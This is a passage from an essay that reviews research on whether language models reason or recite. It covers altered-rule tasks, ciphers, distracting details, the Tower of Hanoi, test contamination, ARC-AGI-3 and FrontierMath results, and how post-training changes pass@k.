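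The argument worked for only one of the ten models, GPT-4, which is now several generations old. The result is mainly of historical interest, as early evidence that a chatbot can do more than reproduce combinations from its training text. But each of the skills certainly appeared in GPT-4's training text, so a critic can still say that the model was recombining them.

### Familiar tasks with altered rules

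A harder test changes the rules of the task. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues took 11 tasks that models did well on and changed an assumption in each. For arithmetic, they changed the base. In base 9, one carries at nine instead of ten, so 27 + 16 is 44 instead of 43. Someone who understands carrying needs to change only one number in the procedure.

The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on two-digit sums when the prompt told it to think step by step.

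| Base | No worked examples | 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 16 | 74.0% | 88.7% |
| 8 | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 88.4% |

GPT-4 could usually say which number comes next in base 9, so it hadn't simply missed the instruction. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10. This suggests that its skill depended partly on how often people write about a base.

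A chess test gave a similar result. GPT-4 correctly judged whether a four-move opening was legal 88% of the time under the normal rules. When the knights and bishops swapped starting places, it was right 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, even though it could say where the pieces stood.

But the sixteen worked sums given as examples in the last column can't cover the thousands of possible questions, so GPT-4 must have adapted some general procedure to base 9. Wu and colleagues also found that models that did better on the normal tasks mostly did better on the altered ones, and they conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist. People would also be slower in base 9, but Wu and colleagues expect they would get the right answers with enough time.

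Small models trained with reinforcement learning still have this weakness. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% when a question's premises contradicted known facts. *MatheMagic* (2025) changed the rules of arithmetic and found that models gave the ordinary answer more often than expected by chance. Neither result is strong evidence about the leading systems of 2026, which are far more capable.

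### Likely and unlikely answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used the training objective to predict a different kind of failure. A model trained to give likely text a high probability should perform better on a task when the right answer is likely text, even if the task has nothing to do with likelihood.

"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-4 on a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. Decoding it is mechanical, so a nonsense message is no harder than a sensible one. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words.

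The size of the shift mattered too. A shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common online as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Someone who accepts the parrot objection would expect this kind of mistake, because the answer is fluent English with a structure similar to the original's but the wrong meaning.

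A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better than earlier models on rare versions of tasks. For example, it was 99.9% accurate at forming acronyms from the second letters of words, compared with 100% for first letters. But on the cipher, its accuracy still ranged from 92% for the most likely answers to 47% for the least likely. It also tended to write more intermediate text before reaching an unlikely answer.

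A bias toward likely text can help. A person deciphering bad handwriting relies on it, and it corrects more errors than it causes when the message is ordinary. It becomes a problem when the right answer is surprising, as it often is in research. For ciphers, a model that can run a short program doesn't need to decode the letters itself, so the whole system becomes reliable even though the model's bias remains.

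### Distracting details and misapplied definitions

Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tried smaller changes in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They changed the names and numbers in school word problems, or added a fact that didn't affect the answer. Computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (not Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the parrot paper) quotes one of the problems in her Yale Review essay *Jagged Intelligence*. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190 because size doesn't affect the count, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis.

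Every model the Apple team tested did worse when the problems contained such details. Nearly every number in a school exercise matters, so a model that has learned the habits of textbook writers will try to use the five, whereas a solver that keeps track of the kiwis will ignore it. The mistake is decent evidence that those models were relying on the form of the exercise at least some of the time.

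In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models could apply the concepts they defined. The models correctly defined concepts from literature, game theory and psychology about 94% of the time, but then often failed to recognize or produce examples of them. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme.

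The finding supports Queloz and Beckmann's warning that a good explanation from a model is weak evidence of its other abilities. However, the models tested are now old, and rhyme is an awkward test for systems that process fragments of words instead of sounds.

### What writing out the steps changes

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), another Apple paper, questioned how much reasoning models gain from their intermediate text. Parshin Shojaee and colleagues tested models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models solved small towers, but their accuracy fell to zero as the researchers added discs. Near that point they also began to write less, although they had not reached their length limit.

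Critics replied that some of the tests were unfair. Alex Lawsen pointed out that some of the paper's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that the answers for tall towers would exceed the token limit. A tower of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 discs take at least 32,767. At seven tokens per move, listing them would take about 230,000 tokens, several times the limit.

This doesn't explain failures on the ten-disc puzzle, which takes only 1,023 moves, but occasional wrong moves might. A solver that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete all 1,023 without an error only 36% of the time. Its failure would show that it is unreliable over long sequences of moves, but not necessarily that it misunderstands the puzzle.

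*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses how a solver can avoid such failures by checking each step and retrying those that fail. In one example, a task has 100 steps, the check rejects half of all attempts, and the solver may try each step up to 12 times. If two in 10,000 accepted steps are wrong, the solver completes the task correctly more than 95% of the time. If one in 100 is wrong, the guaranteed success rate falls to about 36%, and more retries won't help because the errors have already passed the check.

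MAKER, a 2025 system, splits a long task into tiny steps and has models vote on each. Its developers reported that it solved a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake. This showed that a collapse on long puzzles isn't a fixed limit of language models, though it didn't show that a model could discover a strategy, because the developers supplied it.

Written steps help only if the model uses them. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) compares models that write out the current state of a problem after every step with models that rarely do. For the first kind, at most 3% of correct answers followed incorrect steps. The second kind often gave correct answers after incorrect steps, so their written reasoning had little to do with the result. When the researchers inserted a state from a different problem, the first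 kind tended to continue correctly from the new state.

The robot on five cells shows why writing out intermediate steps should matter. A learner that knows only the last two moves loses track of the robot, but if it writes down the robot's cell after each move, it no longer needs a long memory, only a simple rule for going from one cell to the next. In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) similarly say that the parrot metaphor was apt for models with pretraining alone, but that reasoning models, unlike parrots, gain information from what they have just said. They call this a real form of reasoning, though a brittle one because it lacks grounding and common sense.

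### Whether a model has seen the test

All these tests depend on the problems being new. If a benchmark's questions or close copies were in the training text, a high score may measure only memory. Researchers call this overlap contamination and have several ways to look for it.

The most direct way to check whether a model has seen test questions before is to search its training text for them, as OpenAI did with the arithmetic problems it gave GPT-3. This misses paraphrases and translations, and outsiders can rarely do it because companies keep their training data secret. A second way is to compare the model's performance on questions published before and after its training data ended. Melanie Mitchell reports that GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before 2021 and much worse on later ones. This strongly suggests memorization, although the later problems may also have been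 harder.

Researchers can also generate fresh questions from a template, as GSM-Symbolic does, or keep the questions secret. Yu and colleagues released only a tenth of the skills and topics in their test, Skill-Mix. Some models near the top of a public leaderboard had done badly on it, and the researchers suspected that developers had trained those models on material resembling the leaderboard's tests. Secrecy doesn't prevent such training, because a developer can collect thousands of similar problems without seeing the real ones. Unsolved problems offer the best protection, since no solution exists to copy.

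### Results from 2026

*ARC-AGI-3* consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that people can solve all the games. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached about 30%.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives two scores for OpenAI's new model, each obtained with a different harness, the software that presents the game to the model and carries out its moves. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. The second score is useful, but it measures the model plus a well-designed memory, which is a different system.

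Even the lower score is hard to explain as recall. The official games aren't public, and a player has to work out unfamiliar rules from the results of its moves to make much progress. The result overturns the claim, reasonable in March, that models can't learn new games of this sort. It doesn't show that Astra could cope with every kind of novelty, because developers can practise on similar games.

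Models have improved just as quickly at mathematics. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, the best score in July 2025 was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI, which runs the test, corrected many faulty problems in between. OpenAI helped pay for FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems, so the result is weaker evidence that models can solve unfamiliar problems than a result on a fully independent test would be.

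Open problems avoid that difficulty. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it hasn't released. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, which leaves little room for error in the argument. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the result described in the title. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* reports OpenAI's warning that results without a formal proof may contain errors. Mathematicians have had almost no time to examine the manuscripts, so it's too early to count all 722 as established.

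Chen and colleagues had already cited new mathematics as evidence against the parrot objection. Marcus and his co-authors replied that the solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős mostly came from rapidly searching and recombining existing techniques, a view they attributed to fellow mathematician Terence Tao. They added that some Erdős problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them.

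Both points are fair about the early results, but anyone making the first concedes a lot. Most human proofs also recombine existing techniques, and the difficult part is choosing a combination that works. If "recombining" includes finding a correct new proof, then the claim that models only recombine doesn't identify anything they can't do.

### What training after prediction adds

The systems behind these results went through a lot of reinforcement learning, and some had tools. Their success may therefore be weak evidence of what next-token prediction can do alone. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* goes further and says that almost all the intelligent behaviour of current AI comes from later training. Its author asked the base model GPT-2 who was president in 1880. GPT-2 treated the question as part of a sentence and continued with invented history.

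GPT-2 is a poor example for this argument because it was both a base model and tiny by current standards. GPT-3 was also a base model, and it could add when given a few examples. A commenter on the article objects that later training only shifts a model's predictions, and that almost all of the model's information comes from pretraining. The commenter is right that a chatbot still produces text by predicting tokens, but a large enough shift in those predictions can let a model succeed at a task it would otherwise fail.

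Researchers have tried to settle this by giving models many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, called pass@k, is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An invented example shows how training can raise one score and lower another. Suppose a test has two problems, A and B.

| | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 100 attempts |
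|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 2% | 26% | 93% |
| After training | 99% | 0% | 49.5% | 50% |

The trained model does much better on the first try but can no longer solve B. Yang Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given hundreds. They concluded that the training had mostly made the models more likely to find solutions the base models could already produce.

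One objection is that a model given enough attempts can succeed by luck. Answers in one of the competitions Yue and colleagues used are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guesser with 1,024 attempts would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one. Yue's team read some of the base models' solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning in most cases, which weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. The pattern they found isn't inevitable, though. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that its base model failed no matter how many attempts the base model had.

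Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, also found the loss of solutions in models trained to imitate worked solutions, so it isn't peculiar to reinforcement learning. They attribute it to points in the training data where a solver has to choose between several reasonable approaches and nothing in the text explains the choice. In one experiment, a small model had to find a path from the start of a branching graph to a target, and nothing at the first fork showed which branch led there. As training continued, the model became very confident at the fork, whether it chose the right branch or the wrong one. When the researchers presented the same solutions backwards, from the target to the start, there was no choice to make and the loss disappeared.

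The researchers recovered part of the lost ability by forcing the models to begin their solutions in more varied ways. They infer from this that training had suppressed the other approaches without erasing them.

I doubt that "adding" and "drawing out" ability can be sharply separated.

The distinction between creating an ability and bringing out an existing one breaks down in extreme cases, because a language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability. A base model that gave each token of a 1,000-token proof a probability of one half would produce the whole proof about once in 10³⁰¹ attempts. Training that raised this to one attempt in two would have created an ability in any useful sense, even though the base model already gave the proof a nonzero probability.

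*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Laura Ruis and colleagues (2024), estimated how much each of five million pretraining documents had influenced two models' answers. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer. For simple mathematical questions, they rarely did, and the same documents tended to influence answers to different questions of the same type. Many of these documents demonstrated a method, for example in a formula or code. This suggests that the models answered the mathematical questions by using procedures learned from text instead of retrieving answers.

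*Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) scores how strongly memorization influences each token of a model's written reasoning. The scores were higher for applied mathematics and formulas than for counting and capitalizing words. A model can follow a general procedure and still fill in some of its steps from memory.

### Uneven ability

Melanie Mitchell uses the term "jagged intelligence" for systems that do extremely well on some problems and fail on others that look similar. She argues that exams written for people may be a poor guide to what such systems can do. The bar exam, for instance, was designed for candidates who haven't memorized a large part of the internet. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, who gave the detective novel example, as saying more recently that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

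She also warns that a system can be right for the wrong reasons. A network that classified photographs of skin lesions was highly accurate, but it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, because doctors had often photographed malignant lesions next to one. Its accuracy on those photographs would have been a poor guide to how well it would classify one a patient took at home.

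Her account fits the evidence well, from GPT-4 to the reasoning models of 2025. She infers from the unevenness that any world models these systems have are unlike ours. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that they have none or that the gaps are permanent. Within six months, models went from scoring almost nothing on *ARC-AGI-3* to earning a majority of the points. A specific failure is therefore a poor basis for predicting what the next model will be unable to do, but it is a good reason to test a model on the intended job, including unusual cases, before relying on it.
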